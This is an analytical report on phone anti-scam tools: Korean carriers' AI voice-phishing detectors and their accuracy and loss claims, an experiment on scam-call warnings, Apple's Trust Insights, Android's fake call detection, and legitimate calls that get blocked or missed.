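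KT's wording suggests that its 90.3% figure is precision, the share of alerts that were correct. Commsrisk's *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones* quotes a Korean report that the software was right in 90.3% of "1,528 verifiable voice phishing calls" that it had detected. On that reading, about 1,380 of the 1,528 alerts were right and 148 were wrong, including some on ordinary calls about bills.

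Of the alerts it counted as correct, KT confirmed only 392 against the blacklist or as impersonation, and the published accounts don't explain how it judged the other 988. The true precision could therefore be well below 90%. It would be 26% if all 988 were wrong, but that is very unlikely because a blacklist holds only numbers that somebody has reported. The word "verifiable" also suggests that KT left out alerts it couldn't check. If scams are easier to verify than innocent calls, leaving those alerts out makes the precision look higher than it is.

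The 3,000 scams for 2025 are probably confirmed cases, like the earlier 392, rather than alerts KT counted as correct, like the earlier 1,380. At the early pace, KT would have passed 8,000 correct alerts within a year, even without any growth in users. If confirmed cases were still about a quarter of all alerts, KT gave about 11,700 alerts in 2025. About 330 of those would have been wrong at a precision of 97.2%, or about 1,130 at 90.3%. The higher number is still only about one false alarm per 41,000 calls. A user could reasonably take such a warning seriously, provided that KT didn't leave out many alerts it couldn't check.

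These figures don't show how many scams KT missed. If the software caught 3,000 scams and missed 300, its recall was 91%. If it missed 30,000, its recall was 9%, and KT could have reported the same 97.2% in both cases. Recall could have fallen as the reported figure rose from 90.3%, since a company can raise precision by warning only in the clearest cases. KT said it would improve the model and add to its list of trusted numbers, which might have reduced false alarms without lowering recall.

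KT could estimate how many scams its app misses by using police reports, which would identify many of the victims who had the app running and lost money without a warning. SK Telecom has already taken a smaller step. Its app has let users report unwanted calls to the Korea Internet & Security Agency since September 30, 2026. The agency received about 1,300 reports in the first month and hopes to connect the KT and LG U+ apps by the end of 2027, according to 최 (2026), in *SKT 에이닷 음성스팸 신고 '1300건'⋯KISA, "이통사와 협업 음성스팸 분석 성과*. But these reports cover all kinds of spam, and people file them only once they realise something was wrong.

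LG U+ reports 95% accuracy, but GSMA's case study doesn't define the term. The figure could be precision (the share of flagged calls that really were phishing), like KT's, or a score on a set of test calls.

### How alerts become "damage prevented"

KT estimated that its software prevented about 16 billion won in losses in its first two months. The company multiplied the 392 confirmed cases by 41 million won (about $30,000), the average loss per voice phishing case in 2024. That average covers cases in which the scam worked, so KT assumed that all 392 people would have paid without the warning and that the warning stopped them all.

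A better estimate would be

*N* × *p* × *s* × *L*,

where *N* is the number of scam calls with an alert, *p* the share of people who would otherwise have paid, *s* the share of those whom the alert stopped, and *L* the average loss. KT in effect set both *p* and *s* to 1. If one person in ten would have paid and the alert stopped half of them, it saved about 20 people and 0.8 billion won, a twentieth of KT's figure.

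Nobody has measured *p* or *s* for these calls. Most fraud reports from older Americans in the FTC's data mention no loss, and people who hang up rarely file a report. But a call that triggers an alert has usually gone on long enough for the caller to say something incriminating, so the people who receive alerts were in more danger than the average person who picks up.

KT's method also lowers the estimate in two ways. It excludes the 988 unconfirmed alerts, some of which surely stopped a scam. It also uses the average loss for all voice phishing, although many of the confirmed calls involved fake prosecutors or police officers. Police figures for 2025 work out at about 74 million won per case when the caller impersonated an institution, compared with 54 million won overall. KT's 16 billion won is still probably too high, because at KT's average loss, *p* and *s* would together have to reach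 about 28% across all 1,380 correct alerts to justify it.

LG U+'s estimate that synthetic-voice detection alone prevented 290 billion won in losses is much less believable. That is about 53 million won for each of the 5,500 manipulated voices it detected in the first month. LG U+ seems to have assumed that every synthetic voice was a scam that would have cost the victim an average loss. The whole country lost about 107 billion won a month to voice phishing in the first half of 2025, so one carrier's feature would have prevented 2.7 times the national loss in a month.

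SK Telecom's largest figure avoids this problem because it counts fraud attempts rather than money. The company blocked 1.1 billion telecom fraud attempts in 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Filtered First by AI... SK Telecom Blocked 1.1 Billion Telecom Fraud Attempts* (2026). About 850 million of those were text messages, and the calls included ordinary spam. IBK's 590 million won is more informative than any of these totals if it counts transfers the bank stopped. It comes to 23 million won per case, little more than half the average loss KT used.

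### National losses since 2024

If the detectors prevented as much as the companies claim, the effect might be visible in national losses. South Koreans lost 854.5 billion won to voice phishing in 2024 and a record 1,257.8 billion in 2025, up 47%. Losses then fell steeply. The table compares two later periods with the same months a year earlier. Its figures come from 이 (2026), in *정부 '초국가범죄' 대응 1년···보이스피싱 피해액 57.5%↓*. Those for the last quarter of 2025 are the government's ten-month totals minus the police totals in 이데일리's *AI로 의심 번호 거르고 변작기 단속했더니…피싱 피해 `절반`* (2026).

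| Period | Cases | Change from a year earlier | Losses (billion won) | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 4,614 | −25.5% | 271 | −19.6% |
| January–September 2026 | 9,333 | −50.2% | 419.6 | −57.5% |

Losses reached a record in 2025 while KT's and LG U+'s detectors were running, but this doesn't prove that the detectors failed, because losses might have been even higher without them. Losses began to fall in October 2025, before SK Telecom launched its detector that December, and fell much faster in 2026, once warnings were available on Samsung phones and from all three carriers. The detectors may have helped, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

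It leaves just as much room for other explanations. In October 2025 the government opened a 24-hour reporting line, which now answers 98% of calls, up from about 60% under the old weekday service. In November the police, carriers and Samsung began suspending scammers' numbers within ten minutes instead of two or three days, and they have since blocked 115,088 numbers. Police arrested 38,577 phishing suspects in the year to July 2026 and nearly 17,000 people who supplied them with bank accounts, phones and other tools. South Korea also worked with other countries to arrest 405 members of scam gangs abroad. Police have credited the reporting line, the number blocking and raids on devices that disguise foreign calls as local ones.

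Voice phishing cases fell by 50.2% nationwide in the first nine months of 2026, so almost any organisation that acted against them in this period can point to a fall. KT credits its system for blocking suspicious numbers, which is separate from its call detector, with a 25% drop in damage reports between the six weeks before its introduction and the six weeks after, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KT Achieves Phishing Prevention with AI... Damage Reports Down 25%*. Toss Bank and the police ran fraud-prevention classes for 3,426 people. Cases in the areas involved fell by 52.9% between June and September 2026 compared with a year earlier, as 지 (2026) reports in *보이스피싱 52.9% 증발”...토스뱅크·경찰청 합작 ‘동네 베테랑’의 위력*. The nationwide fall was nearly as large, and most of it occurred in places without any classes.

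Some gangs may also have moved to investment and romance scams, which the government treats as newer crimes separate from traditional voice phishing. In less than eight weeks in the summer of 2026, banks suspended transactions on 5,018 accounts after reports of such scams. If gangs switched, voice phishing losses would fall by more than total fraud losses.

Samsung's software updates could provide a fairer test. Galaxy models usually get a new version of One UI in different months, and the detector is on by default once the update arrives. Researchers could compare losses among owners who already had the update with losses among those still waiting for it. Arrests and number blocking would affect both groups at the same time. Owners of newer phones may differ in age and wealth, so researchers would also need each group's losses from before the update, and police would have to record which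 phone each victim used.

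## Warnings and payment delays during a scam: experiments and Apple's Trust Insights

In estimating prevented losses, KT assumes that a warning stops the victim from paying. Detection scores don't measure whether it does, but an experiment in South Korea provides some evidence.

### A staged call from a fake prosecutor

*SCRIPTMIND*, published in January 2026, tested both how accurately models detect scams and how warnings affect people. The researchers recruited 98 adults aged 20 to 59 and analysed answers from 90, in three groups of 30. Each participant sat in a conference room with a tablet and headphones and followed a scripted call from a fake prosecutor's office, based on real scam calls. The caller linked the participant to a crime, set up a recorded interview, asked about bank accounts and finally announced a summons.

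One group saw no alerts, another saw a single alert when the caller asked for financial information, and the third saw alerts throughout the call. These repeated alerts combined an AI prediction of what the caller would say next with the words "Warning!! This is a scam call", the police logo and a warning tone. After each of five stages, participants rated the caller from 1 (an investigator) to 7 (a scammer), with 4 meaning "not sure". The table shows the average ratings.

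| Stage of the call | No alert | One alert, at stage 4 | Continuous alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction of the case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| 2. Accusation | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| 3. Setting up the interview | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| 4. Request for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| 5. Notice of a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

The researchers concluded that a single alert did no better than none. Over the whole call, the group with one alert averaged 5.13 and the group with none averaged 4.73. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time (p = 0.339). The three groups did differ significantly at stages 4 and 5, where the group with continuous alerts was the most suspicious.

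The whole-call average is an unfair test of the single alert, because three of the five ratings came before it appeared. In those three stages the two groups were almost equally suspicious, at 4.68 and 4.67. In the last two, the group with the alert was about one point higher. By a standard calculation from the published averages, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one at stage 5 only about 2% of the time. This suggests that the single alert worked, though the evidence is weaker than if the comparison had been chosen in advance.

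By the end of the call, continuous alerts outperformed the single alert by only 0.1 points. With 30 people in each group, the true difference could be as large as a point. Continuous alerts may have helped more at stage 2, before the caller had asked for anything valuable, but that difference could also be due to chance. The experiment also can't show which part of the continuous alerts mattered, because that group also got a police logo, a sound and predictions that the researchers had selected for their accuracy, whereas a real phone would sometimes show wrong ones.

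At stage 3, suspicion fell in every group. Even participants who saw an on-screen message saying the call was a scam gave an average rating of 4.63, not far above "not sure". The researchers suggest that the caller's persuasive cues had reassured people.

A more basic problem is that the researchers told everyone beforehand that the call might be a scam. Participants were therefore suspicious from the start, with an average rating of 5.37 after the first stage. Someone at home who suspects nothing might benefit more from a warning, or might dismiss it because they already trust the caller. Every participant also heard a scam call, so the ratings can't show whether alerts improved people's judgement or would have made them equally suspicious of a genuine prosecutor.

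The caller was also a recording, so it couldn't respond to the alert as a real scammer could. *SCRIPTMIND* gives the example of a caller who answers a "fake prosecutor" warning with legal threats and forged court documents.

### From suspicion to refusing to pay

The experiment measured suspicion, which doesn't always stop people from paying. *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019), the FINRA Foundation survey that Google cites, asked 1,408 Americans and Canadians about a scam they had reported to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Among those who engaged with the scammer but lost nothing, 71% said they had felt something wasn't right, which is a good reason to make people more suspicious. But another respondent suspected a scam very early and ignored the feeling.

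Google asked 400 users of the test version of Scam Detection about its alerts. It reports that 49% said the alert had made them more cautious, and that the other 51% found it useful for different reasons. Since that covers every respondent, Google seems either to have surveyed only people who found the alert useful or to have offered only favourable answers. The survey had no comparison group and doesn't show how many people hung up or kept their money.

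The best-known figure on interventions by people comes from DeLiema and colleagues. About 53% of their respondents engaged with the scammer, and a fifth of these said an organisation had intervened or tried to. Of that fifth, 51% avoided losing money. The percentages imply a group of about 150 people, of whom about 75 lost nothing.

Among people who engaged, 51% of those who received an intervention avoided a loss, compared with 57% overall, which implies about 58% for those without one. The 51% therefore doesn't show that the interventions worked. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that intervention by tellers and cashiers made a loss slightly more likely.

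That conclusion would also be wrong, because the groups had reached different points in the scam. Interventions usually came when people were about to send money, while many others had dropped out earlier. A fair comparison would use people who reached the counter and met nobody who tried to stop them, but the survey doesn't identify them. If 10% of such people would have changed their minds unaided, the interventions saved about four in ten of those who received one, but if half would have, the interventions achieved almost nothing.

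Some of the people who got help may also have already had doubts. One respondent used another phone to call a credit card company during the scam, and was told to hang up. The type of scam also matters. About 72% of people who engaged with a scam that began by phone lost nothing, compared with 44% for online purchase scams. If tellers and cashiers met more victims of one type than the other, that alone would change their success rate.

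Fewer than 2% of the more than 90,000 people invited to the survey gave usable answers, and those who replied may have had unusually memorable experiences. The test by SK Telecom and the bank IBK has no comparison group either, so some of the customers in its 26 stopped cases might have backed out anyway.

Evidence about older people is thinner still. The experiment included nobody over 59. The average age in the survey was 56, and DeLiema and colleagues don't report separately how interventions worked for older respondents. They cite research on older and younger adults by Kircanski and colleagues, which suggests that strong emotion makes people more susceptible to fraud. A grandmother who believes her grandson is in jail might therefore find it harder to act on an alert than a calm volunteer in a conference room would.

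The survey gives some reason to think a delay could help where a warning fails. People who lost money reported more time pressure than people who engaged but lost nothing. Losses were also more common among those who had nobody to discuss the offer with or chose not to discuss it. A delay reduces the pressure and gives the victim time to call a relative. However, these findings are only correlations, and a delay helps less when the victim is isolated or the scammer stays on the line.

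### How an app checks for coaching

Apple's Trust Insights gives apps information they can use to decide whether to warn a customer or delay a payment. Unlike Scam Detection, which analyses what the caller says, it analyses how the owner is using the phone, and from that estimates whether somebody is coaching them. It arrived with iOS 27, which Apple released to the public in mid-September 2026, according to *iOS 27 now lets apps ask your iPhone if you're being scammed* (Waichulis, 2026). It appears in the iPhone's settings as "Impersonation Risk Detection".

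Suppose a caller has persuaded an 80-year-old woman to move her savings to a "safe" account, and she opens her bank's app. Trust Insights can help only if the bank has built it into the app and she has already turned it on. It is off by default (Christoffel, 2026, *iOS 27 adds scam-prevention feature to iPhone, here’s how to enable it*).

When she sets up the transfer, the app requests an assessment and labels the action as a payment. Apple's *Meet Trust Insights*, a video for developers, also lists categories for account changes, communication and the use of costly resources such as AI, plus one for anything else.

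A machine-learning model on the phone then analyses her interaction patterns, the timing and context of her actions, and basic sensor data. *Apple's new iOS 27 feature looks for signs you're being scammed* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this information can include roughly how many phone calls and emails she has sent or received. Apple says the system never analyses the content of Photos, Messages or Mail, and that the phone discards the data as soon as the assessment is done.

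Only one value leaves the phone. Apple's servers may combine it with information from her Apple Account, including app downloads and purchases, and with checks for unusual activity, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 helps apps detect when a user may be getting scammed*. The process needs an internet connection and can take a couple of seconds. Pogorelec adds that Apple learns what type of action she attempted, so the request isn't completely private.

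The bank's app receives one of three ratings: "unknown" (no evidence of a scam found), "medium" (some evidence) or "high" (significant evidence). The bank then decides what to do. In Apple's example, someone is sending a large sum to a person who claims to be a doctor treating a relative. The rating is "medium", so the app shows a warning and delays the transfer.

This approach has a clear advantage against cloned voices because the software doesn't analyze call audio, so even a perfect imitation of a daughter's voice can't mislead it. Apple also describes no exemption for calls from saved contacts, whereas Scam Detection has one.

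Trust Insights can help only if the victim does something in an app that uses it. Sharon Brightwell gave cash to a courier, and Deborah Del Mastro wired money from shops, so it could have helped them only if they had first used a participating app, for example to move money between accounts.

### What the bank should do with the rating

Apple advises apps not to block an action because of a Trust Insights rating alone, and never to treat "unknown" as low risk. A hypothetical example shows why both make sense. A bank's customers make a million payments, and scammers are coaching the customer in 100 of them. Trust Insights rates 60 of those 100 as medium or high risk, along with 1% of the honest payments, or about 10,000.

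| | Medium or high | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coached payments | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Honest payments | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

If the bank blocked every payment rated medium or high, it would stop about 167 honest payments for each coached one. Some of those honest payments would be for rent or a hospital bill. A warning with a short delay does much less harm to honest customers. If it saved half of the 60 victims and each would have lost $10,000, it would prevent $300,000 in losses, or about $30 for each honest payment it delayed. For most payments, an hour's wait probably costs the customer less than that. The bank could also avoid many unnecessary delays by using other information, such as whether the customer has paid this recipient before.

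In this example, an "unknown" rating lowers the odds of a scam from one in 10,000 to about one in 25,000. But 40 of the 100 coached payments have that rating. If the bank skipped one of its usual checks on "unknown" payments, the customers making those 40 payments would have less protection than before the bank adopted Trust Insights.

*Trust Insights*, Apple's reference page for developers, includes sample code that skips a check when the rating is "unknown", which the presentation warns against. Developers often copy sample code, so some apps could repeat this mistake.

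### Which apps use it, and how well it works

Apple has not named the outside apps that support the feature, according to Zahn's *Apple iOS 27*. It says only that it has used Trust Insights within its own services. iPhone owners can check in the settings, under "Recent Activity", which apps have requested an assessment, but they can't find out in advance whether their bank is covered. A family might turn the feature on for an older parent and wrongly assume that it protects the parent's bank account.

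Apple also didn't state in its presentation how many coached actions the system detects or how often it flags honest ones. But Apple is in a better position than Google to find out. Apps must report how they used each rating, or Apple may limit their requests. They can also report later that a payment was fraudulent. With enough of these reports, Apple could calculate how many of the reported frauds it had rated "unknown", whereas Google has no such record for Scam Detection.

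However, the fraud reports are voluntary, and a bank can report only the frauds it knows about. The reports would leave out victims who never realise they were deceived or are too ashamed to say so. If the system also tends to miss those cases, it would appear to catch a larger share of scams than it does.

Apple also lets an app request ratings for internal testing without changing anything for the customer. A bank could use this to compare the ratings with confirmed frauds for several months before it delayed any payments. It could then run a randomized trial, which the survey couldn't replace. For payments rated "medium", the bank would randomly show customers either a warning alone or a warning with a delay, then compare how much each group lost to fraud. This would be easier to justify than a trial that left some people unprotected, because every customer would get at least a warning.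 If the bank also recorded customers' ages, it could learn whether delays help people in their eighties as much as people in their forties.

### When the scammer asks the victim to turn it off

A victim who will move their savings on a caller's instructions will probably also change a setting, so coaching threatens any protection the owner can turn off. Apple says a cooldown period may apply after someone disables Trust Insights, to protect people "who may have themselves been coached into turning it off". Pogorelec reports that in the released version, changes to the main setting or to one app's access can take up to 24 hours.

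The phone app proposed in *SCRIPTMIND* lets users turn off call analysis instantly at any time. This gives them full control, but a scammer needs only a few seconds of their cooperation to remove the protection.

Apple has used delays before. According to *Security Delays with Stolen Device Protection*, a guide from the University System of New Hampshire, an iPhone with that feature turned on delays certain changes by an hour when it is in an unfamiliar place, including changing the Apple Account password and turning off the feature itself. That delay is meant to stop a thief who has the phone and knows the passcode. An owner being coached by a scammer is often at home, where the phone would not impose the delay. The Trust Insights cooldown has to work against the owner's instructions, which makes it harder to justify.

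A full-day cooldown would outlast most scam calls, including the one to Del Mastro. By the next day, the victim may have slept, spoken to a relative or found out that the daughter is safe. The cooldown would do little against investment frauds, which run for weeks or months. It also preserves only the rating, so if the bank responds with a warning, the victim can still ignore it.

Pogorelec describes the delay as applying to changes to the setting in general, which suggests that turning the feature on can also take up to 24 hours. If so, a son who turns it on because his mother has just had a suspicious call may be too late to protect her that day.

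The cooldown slightly reduces owners' control of their phones, because for up to a day after opting out they may still be sharing a risk rating that they no longer want apps to have. They can still make calls and use their apps, and Apple doesn't block their payments. They also chose to turn the feature on, presumably when nobody was pressuring them. Given how much a coached victim can lose in a day, the cooldown seems justified, provided that Apple explains it clearly before people opt in. It would be harder to defend if Apple turned the feature on by default, because it would then apply to people who had never agreed to it.

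Payment delays, which the bank decides on, interfere with people's choices much more. They could also affect customers who refuse to use Trust Insights. Apple tells apps not to treat a missing rating as low risk either, so a bank might reasonably apply its ordinary checks to anyone without one. If it went further and delayed all of their large payments, people who opted out for privacy would have to wait every time they moved a large sum. This raises the wider question of whether a bank or a family may overrule an adult in this way, though a 24-hour wait to change one setting is among the milder cases.

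## Android's check that a call comes from the contact's own phone

Call screening and Google's Scam Detection both skip calls from saved contacts, so neither protects a grandmother from a scammer who displays her grandson's number. Fake call detection, which Google launched on June 2, 2026, covers those calls. It checks which phone a call comes from, without analyzing the caller's voice.

### How the two phones check a call

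Suppose the grandmother has saved her grandson's number and both use Phone by Google, Google's calling app. When he calls, his phone also sends hers a silent confirmation over Rich Communication Services (RCS), an internet-based successor to text messaging. The confirmation is end-to-end encrypted, so only the two phones can read it. The call goes ahead as usual.

If somebody else calls and displays the grandson's number, no confirmation arrives. Her phone then checks with his real phone whether it is calling her. If the reply is no, her screen shows a warning that advises her to hang up, according to *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026). Before the launch, Android Authority found a version of the warning in the app's code, with the headline "This may not be" followed by the contact's name.

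SecurityBrief's *Google rolls out fake call detection on Android phones* (2026) says a missing confirmation is enough to trigger the warning, but Google says the contact's phone must also answer "no". A confirmation can go missing for innocent reasons, such as a weak data connection. Suppose 5% of genuine calls arrive without one, and one in 10,000 calls that display a contact's number is spoofed. In a million calls, a phone that warned about every missing confirmation would flag 100 spoofed calls and about 50,000 genuine ones. Waiting for a "no" should remove nearly all of those false alarms, because a phone that really is calling wouldn't send one. But a spoofed call probably triggers no warning if the grandson's phone is switched off or offline.

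The check uses no audio, so it works however good the cloned voice is. Android Authority's *Google's got an easy new way to keep you safe* (2026) explains that a scammer with a perfect clone and a spoofed number still can't answer the encrypted query in place of the grandson's phone. Unlike synthetic-speech detectors, the check doesn't have to keep up with every new voice generator, and it doesn't need the phone companies along the route to preserve a signature.

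The check has little effect on privacy. Google doesn't receive the numbers in the owner's contact list, according to Google's *Use caller ID & spam protection*, and SecurityBrief reports that Google can't see the exchange between the two phones. The feature is on by default, and the owner can turn it off.

### Why Google built it

Lynch and colleagues say that many people now refuse to answer unknown numbers, so scammers have started to display numbers their targets know. This is plausible, given how many Americans in Google's survey data ignored calls from unknown numbers. But the launch post gives little evidence of how often scammers do this. It cites $2.95 billion in impersonation losses reported to the FTC in 2024, without separating out the losses from calls that displayed a contact's number.

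Sharma reports that by December 1, 2026, after six months of use, the feature had flagged more than one million suspected fake calls. That is about 5,500 a day. If most of those warnings were right, scammers often spoof contacts' numbers.

Many of the flagged calls may still not have involved a relative's cloned voice. Robocallers have long displayed made-up local numbers, and some match a saved contact by chance. In the United States, up to 10,000 phone numbers share the same first six digits. If a robocaller picks one of them at random and the person who answers has saved five of them as contacts, about one call in 2,000 will appear to come from a contact.

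The total also doesn't show how many warnings were wrong. The check might raise a false alarm if the grandson uses the same number on two devices and the one that isn't calling replies. Google's launch post doesn't explain how the check handles this. Even a very low error rate would produce many false alarms, because people get so many calls from their contacts. If the check covered 100 million genuine calls a day and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would have raised about 180,000 false alarms by December, almost a fifth of the total.

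### Four calls from a grandson

In each of the following examples, the grandmother answers her Android phone and hears a clone of her grandson's voice, crying and asking for bail money.

In the first call, the scammer displays the grandson's saved number, and both phones support the check. The grandson's real phone replies that it isn't calling, so the grandmother gets a warning. The warning doesn't depend on anything the caller says, so it can appear well before a request for money. But the grandmother still has to act on it. She may not see the screen with the phone at her ear, or she may trust a voice she has known for 20 years more than a line of text.

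In the second call, the scammer again displays the grandson's number, but the grandson has an iPhone. His phone can't send a confirmation or answer the query, so she gets no warning. The launch post describes no mark for calls that pass the check, so a confirmed call would look the same as one her phone couldn't check. If her family has told her that the phone warns about fake calls, she might take the lack of a warning as proof that the caller is genuine.

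The third call comes from a new number, and the caller says he has lost his phone. Fake call detection doesn't help here because it works only for saved contacts. It wouldn't have helped Deborah Del Mastro either, because her caller's number had no name attached. However, call screening and Scam Detection may now apply.

In the fourth call, a thief uses the grandson's stolen phone. The check identifies the phone, not who is holding it, so the phone confirms the call and she gets no warning. The thief would normally have to unlock the phone first, and Google is making that harder. Its theft protections, which include remote locking, are on by default on new Android 17 devices, according to Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026). This call is probably much rarer than the other three, because the scammer needs one particular phone.

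### Calls that display a bank's number

A bank doesn't call its customers from a phone with Google's app, so Google built a separate check called verified financial calls. It requires Android 11 or later, a participating bank, and the bank's official app with the customer signed in. When a call appears to come from the bank, the phone checks through the bank's app whether the bank is calling. The bank can also list numbers that it uses only to receive calls, and the phone ends any incoming call that displays one of them.

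Fake call detection only shows a warning, but this feature hangs up and then notifies the customer. That helps someone with dementia, who doesn't have to read or decide anything during the call, but it also makes mistakes more serious. Google's May announcement says the phone ends the call if the app confirms that the bank isn't calling. Google's help page *Protect yourself from likely scam calls* says the phone ends it if the bank "can't confirm" that the call is genuine. Under the help page's rule, a fault in the bank's systems could cut off real calls from its fraud department.

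It is still easier to justify having the phone hang up when the caller claims to be from a bank than when he claims to be a grandson. A customer can call the bank back on the number printed on their card and reach the same department. If the phone wrongly ended a call from a grandson in a real emergency, he might not get another chance to call.

The feature can act only if the caller displays one of the bank's numbers. It wouldn't stop a scammer who calls from an unrelated number and claims to work in the bank's fraud department. Coverage also depends on the bank. Google started with Revolut, Itaú and Nubank, and had several partners by October, according to *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026). One of them, Banco do Brasil, said the work had "already delivered meaningful results". That statement is weak evidence without the number of scam calls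 stopped or genuine calls cut off.

### Calling back and family passwords

Families can check a caller's identity without special software. The grandmother can hang up and call her grandson on the number she already has, or she can ask the caller for a password the family has agreed on. The table compares these methods with Android's check for the same four calls, assuming the scammer doesn't know the password.

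| Call | Android's check | Calling the saved number | Family password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofed number, both phones supported | Warning | Reaches the grandson | Exposes the scammer |
| Spoofed number, grandson on an iPhone | No warning | Reaches the grandson | Exposes the scammer |
| New number, "lost phone" | No check | Reaches the grandson | Exposes the scammer |
| Grandson's stolen phone | No warning | Reaches the thief | Exposes the scammer |

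Calling back works against a spoofed number because spoofing changes only what the recipient's screen shows. A call to the saved number still goes to the real phone, unless somebody has set that phone to forward its calls. Pogorelec reports that Android will block apps from turning on forwarding in the background, and will show a warning if a scammer persuades someone to dial a forwarding code. Google planned to start this in early December on Pixels and some other phones. The change's stated purpose is to protect one-time passwords, but it should also make calling back more reliable.

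The password looks best in the table, but it depends on more things going right. The family has to agree on it beforehand, and the grandmother has to remember to ask for it while she is frightened. A real grandson in trouble might forget it, and she could then refuse to help him. In a kidnapping call, the caller can refuse to let her question the supposed victim.

Calling back needs no preparation, but she has to end a call with someone who sounds desperate. If the grandson doesn't pick up, she still won't know whether the story is true, because he wouldn't be expected to answer from jail. A second number, such as his parents' or his workplace's, would make the method much more reliable.

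The earlier family cases suggest that reaching the real relative is very effective, but that people under stress may not try it in time. Sharon Brightwell and Del Mastro both reached their daughters only after paying. Del Mastro's caller had threatened her family, so hanging up would have seemed dangerous. A second person with another phone could contact the relative while the first keeps talking. These cases probably make calling the relative look rarer than it is, because someone who hangs up and finds the grandson at home has little to report.

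Memory loss is likely to weaken both methods, especially the password. A person with dementia would have to remember that the password exists, what it is and when to ask for it. Calling back takes less memory if the grandson's number is a labelled button on the phone, but the person still has to think to do it. Android's check needs no such effort, because the owner doesn't have to answer a quiz, scan a code or press a button, according to CyberGuy's *Android fake call detection warns you about scams*. These comparisons are based on what each method requires the person to do, which is weaker evidence than a trial with people who have memory loss.

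For most families, calling back is the best habit to teach first, because it works for the three more likely kinds of call, whatever phones people own. A password is a useful backup when the relative doesn't answer or has lost their phone.

### Which phones support the check

Fake call detection is now available worldwide on phones with Android 12 or later. Both people need Phone by Google, which Google says is the default calling app on most Android devices. The feature also requires Google's Contacts and Messages apps, with RCS working.

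SecurityBrief reported in June that Samsung phones were due to get built-in support after the launch. In November, *Samsung's Phone app could start checking if calls from contacts are being spoofed* (Mehta, 2026) described code for a "Caller device check" in One UI 9.5, an unreleased version of Samsung's software. Samsung may still drop the feature. According to the code, it would do the same kind of check, only for saved contacts, and use at most 48 bytes of data per call. For now, Galaxy owners can install Phone by Google and make it their default, though they might lose features of Samsung's calling app.

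Apple doesn't appear to have adopted the check, and PhoneArena's article *Google's June Android Drop is here* presented it as something the iPhone lacks. Apple could add it, because Google built it on RCS, an open standard.

Because both phones must qualify, coverage grows slowly at first. If 40% of a country's phones met the requirements and relatives chose their phones independently, the check would work for only 16% of pairs. At 70%, it would work for 49%. Relatives often buy the same brand, so the real shares could be higher. The grandmother's protection also depends on her grandson's choice of phone and calling app. If he has a Galaxy and uses Samsung's calling app, she isn't protected against calls that spoof his number, even if her phone is a new Pixel with every feature turned on.

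## Legitimate calls that are blocked, missed or abandoned

Any system that stops scammers from reaching an older person will sometimes also stop a nurse, a pharmacist or a grandson calling from a borrowed phone. A wanted call can fail in four ways, and in most of them neither the caller nor the recipient is likely to notice the mistake.

| What happens to the call | Can the caller tell? | Can the phone's owner tell? |
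|---|---|---|
| A carrier blocks it | Sometimes, from an automatic notice | Only by asking the carrier |
| The owner sees a spam label and ignores it | No, it looks like any unanswered call | Only if they doubt the label |
| The caller gives up on the screening assistant | Yes | Only if the phone shows a missed call |
| The assistant answers, but the phone doesn't alert the owner | Usually not | Only by checking the list of calls |

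These can overlap. A caller may hang up on the assistant, and the phone may then fail to tell the owner that anybody called.

### Blocks, labels and false alarms

US carriers keep "do-not-originate" lists of numbers that nobody should be calling from, and block calls that display them. Somos, a company that manages phone numbers, told the FCC that about 70% of all ten-digit combinations should never be used to place a call, because no carrier holds them. It wanted the FCC to make every carrier list all of them. The FCC declined in its order *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025), partly because some carriers can't handle such long lists. Carriers also have no standard way to update their lists in real time, so a clinic's calls from a new number could be blocked because the number is still on a list.

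The trade group USTelecom told the FCC that phone companies already have to troubleshoot in some cases to get public safety calls through. The order doesn't count these calls, but they show that even the most clear-cut kind of blocking can stop legitimate calls.

Spam labels depend on complaints and a number's history, so they are easier to get wrong. In a Google survey from the third quarter of 2023, 31% of 551 US adults (margin of error about four percentage points) reported missing at least one important call in the previous three months because of a wrong spam label. The true share could be higher, since people who never learned of a missed call would have answered no. It could be lower, since some respondents may have blamed the label for a call they would have ignored anyway. The survey counted people rather than calls, so it doesn't show how often labels are wrong.

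A wrong label can seriously harm an individual caller. If Google's 34% fall in answered calls is a relative drop, a clinic that normally reaches 50 of every 100 patients would reach only 33 after its number was wrongly labelled.

Pollsters had this problem years before the current assistants. Gallup complained that blocking apps didn't distinguish its surveys from sales calls, and said the main remedy, changing the outgoing number, was a temporary fix. Scammers also change numbers to avoid being blocked, so a pollster who does it looks more like a scammer to software that tracks calling patterns.

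In-call detectors can make a similar mistake after the owner picks up. The Asia Business Daily reported that some of the false alarms in the first two months of KT's detector in South Korea came during ordinary calls about bills and payment collection. KT hasn't published what share involved bills. These calls are hard to classify because they contain a real request for money. KT plans to add to its list of trusted numbers, which should help large utilities more than a small landlord whose number is on no list. People who have fallen behind on payments get more of these calls, and if a false alarm leads them to hang up, they could lose a chance to avoid a late fee or a disconnection.

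### Callers who give up and alerts that never come

Knutsson warns in *iOS 26 Call Screening lets you skip spam calls* that some legitimate callers hang up when an assistant asks why they are calling. One iPhone owner wrote on a user forum that the questions confused a delivery driver, who gave up, so the package came a day late. The owner was otherwise pleased, because scam and spam calls had stopped completely.

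A home-care agency trying to fill a missed visit might also give up on the call, which would matter more than a late package. Silence also caused most of the wrongly blocked calls for RoboHalt, a call-screening assistant built for research. Callers who stammer or struggle with the assistant's language probably have more trouble than most.

An abandoned call does less harm if the owner sees it and calls back. *PSA*, a post on Apple's developer forum, describes a developer's tests of call screening on iOS 26.0 and a beta version of 26.1. When the caller hung up without answering the assistant's questions, the iPhone showed no missed-call notification and no badge on the Phone app. The call appeared only in the list of recent calls. The locked iPhone also didn't light up during screening, so an owner without an always-on display would have missed the transcript too.

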